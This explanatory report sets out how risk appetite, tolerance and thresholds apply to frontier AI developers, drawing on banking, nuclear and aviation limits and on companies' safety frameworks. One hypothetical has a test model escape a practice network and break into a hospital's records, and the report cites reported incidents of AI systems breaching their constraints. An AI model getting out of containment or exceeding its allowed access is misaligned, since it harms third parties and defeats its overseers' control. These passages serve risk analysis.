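# Risk Appetite, Tolerances and Thresholds at AI Developers

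## What risk appetite, tolerance and thresholds mean

Risk appetite is the amount and type of risk that an organisation is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. Few organisations have the same appetite for every kind of risk. A drug company may fund research that will probably fail, yet allow almost no error in the factory that fills its vials. To keep to these differences, organisations write down their appetite, set limits for each kind of activity, watch for measurable signs that a limit is near, and name the people who must act when it is. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published policies on the gravest harms their models might cause. These policies, called frontier safety frameworks, contain some of the same parts. Appetite, tolerance and threshold sound alike and people often use them interchangeably,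 so a numerical example is the easiest way to explain them.

### From a bank's capital to the cap on one desk

An organisation's risk capacity is the most risk it could bear before it failed or broke its obligations. For example, a hypothetical bank has $10 billion of capital, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Its regulator requires it to keep at least $7 billion, so its risk capacity is $3 billion.

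The board wants to stay well below that limit. It sets the bank's risk appetite at $1 billion a year, the most the bank will put at risk in pursuit of profit. It then allocates $700 million to lending, $200 million to trading, and $100 million to fraud and computer failures. Each of these amounts is a risk tolerance, the level of risk that the bank must not exceed in that category. Trading has many desks, and the bank caps the government bond desk at $20 million. The bank may also set an escalation trigger, a lower figure, say $15 million, at which the head of the desk must inform the chief risk officer.

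Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and a cap in dollars covers only the severity. No bank can promise that trading will never lose more than $200 million. A fuller version of the rule would require the chance of losing more than $200 million on trading in any one year to stay below 1 in 100. A tolerance that states both a likelihood and a severity is a risk threshold.

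The example follows the structure of *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), which the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, wrote for large banks and their supervisors. Under the *Principles*, a bank cannot measure its total risk just by adding up its desks' limits. It has to consider how its risks move together, because ten desks that each stay within their limit can all lose money on the same day. If the bond desk finds a good opportunity, the bank may raise that desk's limit by taking less risk in another business line or by transferring another line's unused limit, provided that total risk stays within the appetite the board agreed.

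### Where the words come from

The Financial Stability Board reported in 2011 that banks had not yet widely adopted effective risk appetite frameworks. It also found that key terms differed between countries and even within a single institution, so it set out to settle the definitions. The Board acknowledged in a footnote that authors use "risk appetite", "risk tolerance" and "risk limits" with slightly different meanings, but it kept only "risk appetite" and "risk limits". It would call the tolerance for trading in the example above a risk limit.

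Outside finance, the usual reference is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its guidelines, *Risk management* (2018), which practitioners call ISO 31000, define risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect may be good or bad. The guidelines define eight terms, but not appetite or tolerance. Both are defined in ISO's companion vocabulary, ISO 31073, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces without change. The vocabulary defines appetite as the amount and type of risk that an organisation is willing to pursue or retain, which is close to the banking sense. It defines tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards) in order to achieve its objectives. This definition doesn't specify a level of risk, so it isn't enough on its own to tell when an organisation has taken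 on too much.

The third source is COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a private American body sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. Under COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), a board reviews and challenges the company's risk appetite together with its strategy, because every possible strategy carries its own risks. COSO has used "tolerance" differently from the first two sources, to mean the acceptable variation in performance around an objective. For example, a bank that aims to increase its lending by 10% might accept anything between 8% and 12%. Growth of 15% would be outside that tolerance, and the 2017 framework notes that exceeding expectations can worry a company as much as falling short.

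Writers on AI inherited this confusion and added to it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists "risk limits", "tolerability limits" and "risk tolerances" as other names for a risk threshold, and notes that some people in business call it an appetite. It also points out that OpenAI's 2023 framework used "risk thresholds" for levels of model ability, without specifying the likelihood or severity of harm.

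In this report, risk appetite is an organisation's broad willingness to take risk, which can be high for one kind of activity and low for another. Risk tolerance is the level of risk in one category that the organisation must not exceed. A risk threshold is a tolerance that specifies a likelihood and a severity. Risk refers only to harm here, unlike in ISO 31000.

### Risk to the company and risk to everyone else

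That departure has a precedent in safety engineering. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts ISO 31000, which covers anything that might affect an organisation's objectives, with ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards that defines risk as the probability and severity of harm to people. The paper gives priority to Guide 51 for AI because the main aim is to protect life. Koessler and colleagues similarly distinguish business risk, the company's own exposure to financial loss, lawsuits and reputational damage, from societal risk, which covers deaths, economic damage and disruption among the public.

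A company is entitled to choose its appetite for business risk because its investors knew they might lose their money, and they collect the gains if the company does well. Societal risk falls on people who did not choose it and who may get little of the benefit. Some banks carry both kinds of risk, because their failure would damage the financial system. The Financial Stability Board's principles are part of a wider effort to reduce moral hazard at these banks, which is the temptation to take risks when somebody else will cover the loss.

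The bank's method also fails when the harm falls on outsiders. A bank's board can work down from its capital, which limits what the bank can afford to lose, but capital provides no such limit for a disaster that harms other people. Larger reserves help a developer survive a bigger fine, but they do not make a pandemic more bearable for the people who catch the disease. A tolerance for catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death or comparable damage (each law or framework sets its own figure), therefore has to rest on a judgement about what other people should have to bear. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to make that judgement, but add that companies already make it without stating it. In their illustration, a firm that releases a model may in effect be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone uses the model's instructions to acquire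 a biological weapon.

When a company considers a release, it has to divide its attention between the danger to the public and business risks such as liability, damage to its reputation, and the possibility that a rival is about to launch something similar. Fear for its reputation gives the company some reason to avoid disasters. But a low appetite for business risk is a poor substitute for a tolerance on societal risk, because the company can lose no more than its own value, and the harm to others can exceed that.

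Many of the hazards in question existed before AI did. Criminals, for example, attacked computer networks long before they had language models. For such hazards, Koessler and colleagues would usually measure marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline. They want this increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. The choice of baseline is unsettled, and Ziosi and colleagues find developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. The same system can look harmless against one of these baselines and dangerous against another.

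### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

An AI developer needs something to measure before it can act on a tolerance. Koessler and colleagues compare three kinds of threshold that were emerging in laws and company policies when they wrote, explaining what each one measures and what it is suited to.

A compute threshold is a quantity of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations as posing systemic risk and places heavier duties on their providers. Compute is useful for setting thresholds because developers can count it and can forecast it early in development. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm, but both relationships are loose. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first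 filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, never to decide whether a model may go ahead.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer needs to add safeguards or halt. A developer might set one at the point where a model can guide a person with little training through producing a known toxin, and then test each new model for that ability. Capability is a better guide to danger than compute, but it is still a proxy, since the same skill can help a chemist find a drug or a terrorist find a poison. The harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Two models with identical test scores carry different risks if one is open to the public and the other serves a few vetted laboratories.

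A developer or regulator sets a risk threshold by stating directly how much harm, at what likelihood, is too much. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, a threshold in the form Koessler and colleagues suggest could require that a model not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Risk thresholds are the type of threshold closest to what the public cares about, but they are also the hardest to apply, because there are few past incidents to count and any estimate relies on modelling and expert opinion.

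Because of that trade-off, they recommend that a company first decide how much risk is too much (the risk threshold), then work out which capabilities would push risk past that level (the capability thresholds), and base its daily decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities. Without a risk threshold, a company has no assurance that its capability thresholds keep risk at an acceptable level, and it may unintentionally be strict about one hazard and lax about another. Developers had mostly skipped the first step when Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024. Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues still describe capability thresholds as the most common criterion in the field, and they object that such thresholds mainly capture whether a harm is possible and often leave out the circumstances that make it likely.

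The companies' promises are part of the explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks with capability thresholds in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Governments at the summit also said they intended to identify levels at which risk would be severe without mitigation. Koessler and colleagues report that the companies' commitments left the choice of measure to each signatory. A company could therefore keep its promise without stating a probability of harm, since it could define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards, the deployment setting, or other factors.

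### Two meanings of a "single" tolerance

A developer may want to be bold in research while holding one tolerance for catastrophe. "One tolerance" can mean two things.

A developer can set a uniform risk tolerance, the same for every catastrophic hazard, whether the deaths would come from a biological attack, a cyberattack on a power grid or an AI system that escapes human control. Koessler and colleagues see a benefit in using the same limit for hazards measured in the same unit, such as expected deaths, because safety spending then goes where it averts the most harm. The total risk still depends on the number of hazards. If a developer allows each of five separate hazards a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year, the total is about 1 in 2,000 a year. US rocket launch regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a combined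 limit of 100 in a million, which left the total almost unchanged and let operators choose how to divide it between the hazards.

It can also mean a fixed ceiling that doesn't change with the risks the company takes elsewhere. This is stricter than the bank example, where one desk can use part of another's risk limit. Under a fixed ceiling, a developer that is cautious in finance or product design still can't accept more risk from a model that might help someone build a weapon. Koessler and colleagues are less strict. They would let large benefits justify a higher risk threshold, and they want thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them while risk estimates remain unreliable. But they also argue for setting the level in advance, because a company that has already built a valuable model has strong incentives to find its risk acceptable.

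A single tolerance can mean one that is the same for every hazard or one that stays fixed over time, and a developer could have either without the other. It might set a different tolerance for each hazard and never change any of them, or set the same tolerance for all and raise it whenever it had a promising model. Aggressive research makes it harder to keep a tolerance fixed in particular, because every promising model is a reason to raise it. Strict conduct rules, which forbid or require an act whatever its expected benefit, might help keep the tolerance fixed or might only control behaviour that has little to do with catastrophe. The questions are whether a developer can keep a fixed tolerance for catastrophic risk while it pursues research aggressively and enforces such rules, and whether that tolerance should be the same for every hazard.

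## Setting a different appetite for each kind of risk

A developer that wants to be bold in research and strict about catastrophic risk has to put both positions in writing, or managers will guess at them. Boards do this in a risk appetite statement, a short document that sets out how much of each kind of risk the organisation will take. *Managing your risk appetite*, a 2006 British Treasury guide, explains that managers pass up good opportunities when they don't know which risks they may take or believe that their superiors dislike risk. It adds that an organisation that is cautious about everything tends to stifle creativity.

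### How a board writes the statement

HM Treasury's *Orange Book*, the British government's handbook on risk management, makes boards responsible for deciding which risks to take and to what extent. The Government Finance Function's *Risk Appetite Guidance Note* (2021) explained to civil servants how to make these decisions. The Treasury removed the note from its website in July 2026 because it was out of date, but it is still a clear account of how to write a risk appetite statement.

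Setting appetites by type of risk starts with a list of categories. The Orange Book offers 13, including strategy, legal, financial, technology, security and reputational risk, and sorts them mostly by cause. Only the definition of property risk, which also covers poor safety management, mentions harm to the public. An AI developer that copied the list would have no obvious category for the risk of a pandemic, so it would need to add one.

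The board then places each category on a scale. The Government Finance Function's main example has five levels, from averse to eager, and describes what each level means in practice for each category. The descriptions for legal risk and technology are roughly as follows.

| Level | Legal risk | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Averse | Avoid anything that someone could challenge, even unsuccessfully | Generally avoid new systems |
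| Minimal | Act only if very sure of winning a challenge | Adopt only what is essential to protect current operations |
| Cautious | Act if reasonably sure of winning | Consider established, mature systems |
| Open | Accept a troublesome challenge if a win is likely and the gain outweighs the harm | Consider new systems that would improve the service |
| Eager | Accept a high chance of losing if the benefits could be exceptional | Treat new technology as a key to the service |

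These descriptions are more useful than the labels, because two directors can agree on "cautious" and mean different things by it. Other organisations can borrow them. For example, the office of Staffordshire's police, fire and crime commissioner used the same table in its *Detailed appetite matrix by risk categories*. An organisation that borrows the table has made no commitment until its board picks a level in each row.

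A level on the scale can refer to inherent risk, which is the risk before any safeguards, or to residual risk, which is the risk that remains after them. The Government Finance Function asks organisations to specify which they mean. On one of its sample scales, an averse organisation undertakes only activities with virtually no inherent risk. An AI developer this averse to catastrophe could not train a model able to help someone build a biological weapon, however good its safeguards. If it was averse only to residual risk, it could train the model and even release it, provided it had good evidence that the safeguards worked.

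Next, the board gives its reasons. The Government Finance Function says a risk appetite statement should describe the organisation's typical challenges and how it would justify different outcomes. Staff can then work out what the board would want in a situation nobody foresaw.

Each category also needs a tolerance. The Government Finance Function asks organisations to set two positions. The optimal position is the level of risk at which the organisation aims to operate, and the tolerable position is the level at which it is willing to operate. A hospital trust might aim to have 2% of its building projects run late and be willing to accept 5%. Indicators can alert managers before a risk passes the tolerable position. They can also show that an organisation is spending money to reduce a risk further than it needs to. Each category needs an owner who watches its indicator and answers to the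 board for the risk.

Officials may exceed the tolerable position, unlike a strict tolerance, if they record their justification and obtain approval. In some cases, this means asking a minister for a formal direction.

Senior managers usually draft the descriptions together, and the board approves them. Internal auditors may later ask for evidence that the board considered the statement and that people used it in making decisions. The board reviews the statement from time to time and whenever circumstances change significantly, as they did for many public bodies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

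When an organisation reviews its risk appetite, it can hide the fact that it has been carrying too much risk by raising the appetite it states. The Government Finance Function tells organisations not to reset their statements to change how a tolerated risk looks, but it does let them recognise that circumstances have forced them to accept more risk. Outsiders can find it difficult to tell these two cases apart, particularly if the organisation doesn't publish its reasons. The Government Finance Function also suggests that if nobody is acting to reduce a risk that exceeds the stated appetite, the organisation should ask whether its real appetite is higher than it stated.

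### Bold and averse in the same statement

The Government Finance Function's sample statements show how far appetite can vary within a single category. The sample for finance is "Averse for financial propriety and regularity risks" but "Open in relation to our budget spend". The imaginary organisation will accept almost no risk of misusing public money, but it wants to use its whole budget, so it plans to spend more than it has and expects some projects to slip. Its metric for this risk is the planned excess, which starts the year at a set number of millions of pounds (left blank in the sample) and has to shrink every quarter.

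Another sample covers leaks of information, where the organisation's appetite for risk falls as the possible harm grows. It is open to risk with ordinary official documents because staff need to share them to do their jobs. It has a minimal appetite for risk with secret documents and is averse to risk with top secret ones, whose disclosure could threaten national security or cause widespread loss of life.

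Most rows of the sample statement have no number. Instead, the board receives regular assurance that procedures are in place and staff are trained. That is enough to show that an organisation follows its procedures, but not how much risk remains when it does.

### An invented statement for an AI developer

The table below is an invented risk appetite statement for an imaginary AI developer. Its numbers are only illustrative.

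| Kind of risk | Appetite | Metric | Warning level | Limit | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed research | Open | Share of the year's research computing spent on projects that produced nothing usable | 40% | 60% | Head of research |
| Product quality | Cautious | Share of customers' requests in a month that fail because of a fault in the product | 0.5% | 1% | Head of product |
| Legal and ethical conduct | Averse | Breaches of the law or of the company's conduct rules | 1 credible report | 0 confirmed breaches | General counsel |
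| Catastrophic harm | Fixed tolerance | Estimated chance per year, after safeguards, that the company's models add to the risk of an event killing 1,000 or more people, all hazards together | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Chief risk officer |

The company is open to failed research because most new ideas don't work, and it loses only its own time and money when they fail. It might investigate if fewer than 10% of its research projects failed, since that would suggest that its researchers were attempting only safe projects. It is cautious about product quality because customers build their own work on its models, although it can compensate them for an outage. It is averse to misconduct because it does not want staff to weigh breaking the law against the profit it might bring.

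The fourth row, catastrophic harm, has no place on the scale from averse to eager. The board can raise the limit on failed research to 70% in a year when it has an unusually promising idea, but such an idea doesn't allow it to raise the limit on catastrophic harm. Nor can it use unused risk from another row to offset a breach of that limit. Such a transfer would also be difficult in practice because the four rows have four different units. A bank can move risk between desks because it measures every desk in dollars, whereas the board would have to invent an exchange rate between failed experiments and deaths. The Government Finance Function similarly observes that public bodies find appetite statements harder to write than banks do, because public bodies measure their results in many different units.

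The company can count the failures in the first three rows, but it can only estimate the chance of a catastrophe. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit, the company would still have about a 99% chance of getting through a decade without a catastrophe, and its managers could easily take that as proof that they were within the limit. The wide gap between the warning level and the limit allows for some error in the estimates, but estimates of this kind could be wrong by more than a factor of five.

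### One event, several rows

Categories work less well for events that don't fit into just one. Suppose the imaginary developer uses a practice network to test whether a new model can break into computers. An engineer accidentally leaves the network connected to the internet, and the model breaks into a real hospital's records.

The head of research might record this as a failed experiment that wasted a few hours of computing, a trivial amount for a row with a limit of 60%. The general counsel would see possible unlawful access to a computer and a report to the authorities. The chief risk officer would see a model that got out of a test environment and attacked a third party. Nobody died, so the event is far below the 1,000 deaths in the fourth row, but it is a reason to raise the estimate in that row. If only the head of research's view counts, the company has stayed well within its appetite.

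Accidents of this kind have already been reported. The Business Times' *Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions several incidents in which experimental AI systems violated their constraints, including a reported breach of Australia's health-system database by an OpenAI model.

When a decision touches several categories, the Government Finance Function asks officials to weigh them against each other and record how they reached their judgement. Its example is an organisation that is likely to fail to deliver a service. The organisation could invest to prevent this, but the investment would strain its budget, and it has a low appetite for both risks. Weighing makes sense there because the organisation has authority over both the budget and the service and can trade one for the other. But weighing would defeat the purpose of a fixed tolerance, because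 a large enough benefit in one row could always outweigh a small excess in another. It is safer for the developer to check an event against every row it touches and apply the strictest. The head of research could then not close the hospital case alone.

### Orphan risks

Other risks don't fit in any row. For example, the developer's chatbot might make a million users slightly more likely to believe false things about an election. The product would be working, no employee would have broken a law and no one would have died, so under the invented statement nobody would be responsible for noticing the problem.

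Maynard's preprint *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026), also published in full in his newsletter, *Future of Being Human*, is about how such gaps arise. He compares the voluntary and legally required safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. Because the documents are dated and their old versions are archived, he can trace which risks each company added or removed, and when.

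Maynard's leading example is persuasion, the use of a model to change people's beliefs. OpenAI's December 2023 framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, with its own scale from low to critical. OpenAI dropped it from the April 2025 version. By then, the company had limited the framework to severe harms, meaning events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and it said that persuasion did not fit. It would instead address persuasion through its usage policies and misuse investigations. Maynard accepts that these responses were real, but points out that they had no published thresholds or advance commitments. In May 2026, OpenAI published another document to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. This document covered many of the same concerns under the name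 "harmful manipulation", and OpenAI described its approach to the category as exploratory. Maynard finds little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in the meantime, and concludes that regulators had begun to influence the list of risks.

He uses the documents to identify four filters that determine which risks stay in companies' voluntary frameworks: whether the company can measure the risk, whether the harm is severe enough, whether someone can audit it, and how much managing it would disadvantage the company against its competitors. He calls the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those that regulators select for it the "safety differential". Companies describe hard-to-measure harms such as manipulation fluently and in detail where the law requires disclosure, but omit them from most of their voluntary frameworks.

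The history of persuasion is good evidence for the severity filter, because OpenAI gave severity as its reason for dropping that risk. Competitive cost is harder to establish from documents alone, since a company is unlikely to write down that it dropped a risk because its rivals had. The comparison also covers only what companies publish, and a company may manage a risk that it never mentions. Maynard drafted the paper with Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, one of the four companies he compares, and then spent three days rewriting it without the model's help.

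Writing a tolerance for catastrophe naturally creates the severity filter. The invented statement needs a figure such as 1,000 deaths so that people can tell what counts as a catastrophe, and that row then excludes everything below the figure. A developer could add a fifth row for non-catastrophic harm to users and the public, although it would struggle to find a good metric. At a minimum, it could make one person responsible for collecting incidents that fit no row and reporting them to the board at each review.

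### What Anthropic told its investors

Developers' frontier safety frameworks cover the last row of the invented statement. A share prospectus covers much more of a company's business. Anthropic published one on 26 October 2026, before its shares began trading in November. Anthropic and its founders raised more than $107 billion through the offering and related private sales, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

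Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, which gives it an advantage over a company's other publications. But it is written for people who might buy the shares, so it describes danger from their point of view. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing. Anthropic warns there that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which could lead to safety incidents, regulation and damage to its reputation, and "could adversely affect our business". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company tells people who aren't investors little about the risks they face, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for them.

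The length of a company's list of risks is a poor guide to its risk appetite. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list many risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, 2026). Warning of a danger protects a company whether or not it intends to do anything about that danger.

Anthropic's business plan, as Reuters and one commentator describe it, implies a high appetite for research risk. Reuters, which saw the company's prospectus before publication, reported that it described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". New models bring in customers and therefore revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's interpretation based on a close reading of the prospectus, adds that the core of the plan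 is to use AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. It also finds that the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and leaves any slowing of the pace to action by the whole industry.

The prospectus is less clear about catastrophic risk. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* (2026) reports that the company regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and can't guarantee they will be correct. These disclosures are candid, but an investor can't tell from them what chance of disaster would lead the company to hold a model back.

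Some of the disclosures resemble Maynard's orphan risks. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that regular use of its product could affect mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour in ways that "are not yet fully understood". Disclosing a risk does not by itself set a limit on it or make anyone responsible for it.

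Anthropic also told investors that safety work was "resource-intensive" and that it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) lists two agreements for computing power, one to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and another to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, a rival developer, by 2029. The second would cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity was available. Six months of those payments would come to $18.6 billion, more than Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Its revenue was growing fast, however, and Mowshowitz puts the third quarter alone at $16.8 billion.

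Bills of this size give a company a reason not to delay a model, because it owes the money whether or not it has something new to sell. That doesn't prove it would release an unsafe one. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, enough to pay for a long delay.

### Why spending is weak evidence

Anthropic did not disclose how much it spends on safety research in the prospectus that Reuters reviewed. It had said separately in September 2026 that safety work took up about 6% of its research computing during one sample week in July. That figure alone does not show how much the company cares about safety or prove that it has a high appetite for risk.

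The figure covers only one week, which may not have been typical, since a single large training run could change the proportions. It leaves out the computing that Anthropic uses to serve customers. It also leaves out salaries, though some safety work needs many people and little computing, such as interviewing biologists about which steps in making a weapon are hardest. The figure also depends on what the company counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and a better product, so a company could reasonably count that work as safety or as product development.

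The share of computing devoted to safety can also move in the opposite direction from the amount. If a developer triples its research computing in a year and cuts the safety share from 6% to 4%, the amount doubles. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much more dangerous its models have become.

Even a complete account of a company's safety spending would not show its risk appetite, which is the risk it accepts after that spending. A developer that devotes 20% of its computing to safety but releases every model on schedule, whatever the test results, has a higher appetite for risk than one that devotes 6% but shelves any model that fails a test. A developer might also spend little on safety because its models are too weak to pose serious danger, or spend a lot because they are alarming.

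Spending is better evidence of a developer's risk appetite when there is a stated tolerance to compare it with. Suppose the imaginary developer's estimate of catastrophic risk rose to 1 in 5,000 a year, twice its limit, and it kept releasing models without adding to its safety budget or restricting their use. By the Government Finance Function's test, its real appetite would be higher than the one it wrote down, which the budget alone couldn't show.

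## Setting a tolerance for catastrophic risk

The imaginary developer in the last section allowed its models to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the annual chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. A real board would have to defend a figure like that. It can start with the limits other industries already set on how often a disaster is allowed to happen, although those figures are easy to misread.

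### What the limits in aviation and nuclear power cover

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft manufacturers, gives the American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. The limit applies separately to each catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The aircraft as a whole may therefore carry more risk. A design with 100 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would suffer one about once every 10 million flight-hours.

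The FAA also states the limit in words, requiring a manufacturer to show that it does not expect the failure to happen during the whole working life of all aircraft of that type. This roughly matches the numerical limit. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, they fly 60 million hours in total, and a failure exactly at the limit has about a 6% chance of happening at least once.

The FAA treats a calculation that meets its probability limit as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" that a design is safe, because such calculations are uncertain. With narrow exceptions, it also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule without estimating any probability. It would have to show that a dangerous model stays contained, or refuses to help with a weapon, even if one safeguard stops working.

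British nuclear regulation uses two bounds on risk. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), tells inspectors to regard a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year. For accidents at a site that would kill 100 or more people, the bounds are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year.

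A developer that took "1 in 10,000" from the nuclear rules and applied it to a catastrophe would be using a limit for one death as a limit for thousands. The imaginary developer's tolerance is ten times ONR's upper bound for 100 deaths, and it covers events at least ten times as deadly. The comparison isn't exact, because ONR's figure covers one site and the developer's covers all its models worldwide, but nobody could defend the developer's figure by saying that the nuclear industry accepts the same.

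### Lower limits for deadlier events

Regulators generally want large accidents to be rarer than small ones. The FAA allows failures that cause passengers physical distress, and possibly injuries, about once in 100,000 flight-hours. It allows failures that kill or seriously injure a few people about once in 10 million flight-hours, and catastrophic failures about once in a billion. ONR's draft similarly cuts the permitted frequency of an accident to a tenth each time the radiation dose to someone outside the site rises tenfold.

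When the harm is measured in deaths, regulators can draw the limit as a line on a graph called an F/N diagram. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, and the vertical axis shows how often events kill at least that many people. An operator estimates its own curve and has to keep it below the regulator's line. The slope of the line shows how much worse the regulator considers one large disaster than many small ones. The table below compares two invented lines that both start at 1 in 10,000 a year for ten deaths.

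| Deaths in one event | Limit falls in proportion to deaths | Limit falls with the square of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 million a year | 1 in 100 million a year |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 1 billion a year | 1 in 100 trillion a year |

The imaginary developer has a single point instead of a curve. Its limit treats an attack that kills 1,000 people the same as a pandemic that kills a million, so the developer would still comply if all the risk it allows came from the pandemic. A curve would prevent this by setting lower limits for deadlier events, but nobody could show that an AI model meets a limit of 1 in 100 trillion. A developer could compromise by setting limits at two or three points, for example at 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million deaths, and relying more on the design of its safeguards than on calculation for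 the deadliest events.

### As low as reasonably practicable

When a risk falls between ONR's two bounds, a nuclear operator has to keep reducing it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The duty comes from Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 and applies to employers in general. Koessler and colleagues describe the usual test, under which an operator may stop when the cost of a further improvement would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

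In ONR's assessment of the UK HPR1000 reactor design, for example, the estimated risk of an accident killing 100 or more people was well below the upper bound and slightly above the lower one. ONR's assessor concluded that further changes were likely to be grossly disproportionate unless they were easy to make. The design didn't have to reach the lower bound, below which inspectors stop asking for improvements, provided the estimate is credible. The 2026 draft calls this bound the "regulatory focus level" and says that it is not a target.

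ONR expects plants to meet the upper bound, but an old plant that doesn't may continue operating if its operator shows that no practicable improvement is available in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk. Otherwise, ONR considers shutting the plant down. Operators have a legal duty to reduce risk, but the bounds themselves have no legal status. One of the most developed systems of risk limits therefore lacks the kind of fixed ceiling that this report is testing.

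ALARP would still be useful to a developer with a fixed ceiling, because it discourages the developer from treating the ceiling as a target. However, the amount it requires the developer to spend depends heavily on the assumed severity. Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance that a developer's models cause an event with 1,000 deaths, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000 a year. It would save an average of 0.005 lives a year, worth $50,000 if the developer values a life at $10 million. If costs become grossly disproportionate at ten times the benefit, the developer has to spend up to $500,000 a year on the safeguard. If the event would kill a million people, that figure rises to $500 million.

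A developer that considers only modest disasters can use the ALARP principle (reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable") to excuse itself from expensive safeguards. Koessler and colleagues report other criticisms of ALARP, including that it is vague, encourages harmful caution and stifles innovation.

### Three ways to choose the level

Koessler and colleagues reviewed limits in several industries and found three main ways in which regulators decide how much risk is acceptable.

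A regulator can base a tolerance on the risks that people already take, an approach economists call revealed preference. Some regulators have used the risk of driving. The method assumes that people know roughly how dangerous an activity is, choose it freely and would accept a similar danger elsewhere. Drivers choose when to travel and benefit from the journey, whereas someone who dies in a pandemic that began with an AI model may never have used one. Driving also kills people in many separate accidents, which a society can absorb more easily than the same number of deaths in a single week.

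Most regulators appear to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and many now limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million a year. Regulators who copy a limit assume that the original was sound and that the two activities have similar benefits. America's nuclear regulator compared nuclear power with coal because coal was the competing way to generate electricity. It is hard to find a similar comparison for AI, which can write software, design drugs and tutor children.

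The limits that a developer might copy for disasters also differ. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an event with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million a year, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion a year, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. The frequencies that the British and Swiss authorities call unacceptable are just as far apart, at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a billion a year.

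Some of this 100,000-fold gap may come from differences in what the limits cover, since a limit for one tunnel has to be lower than a limit for a national industry to keep total risk the same. A developer could still find a respectable precedent for almost any number it chose. The imaginary developer's tolerance is at the top of the range, a level the British authority calls unacceptable.

The remaining method is cost-benefit analysis, in which a regulator estimates the harms and benefits of an activity and sets the limit where the benefits still justify the harms. Few regulators have done this systematically. Shipping regulators are an exception. They calculated aviation's benefit per death, using airlines' revenue to measure benefit, and applied that ratio to ships.

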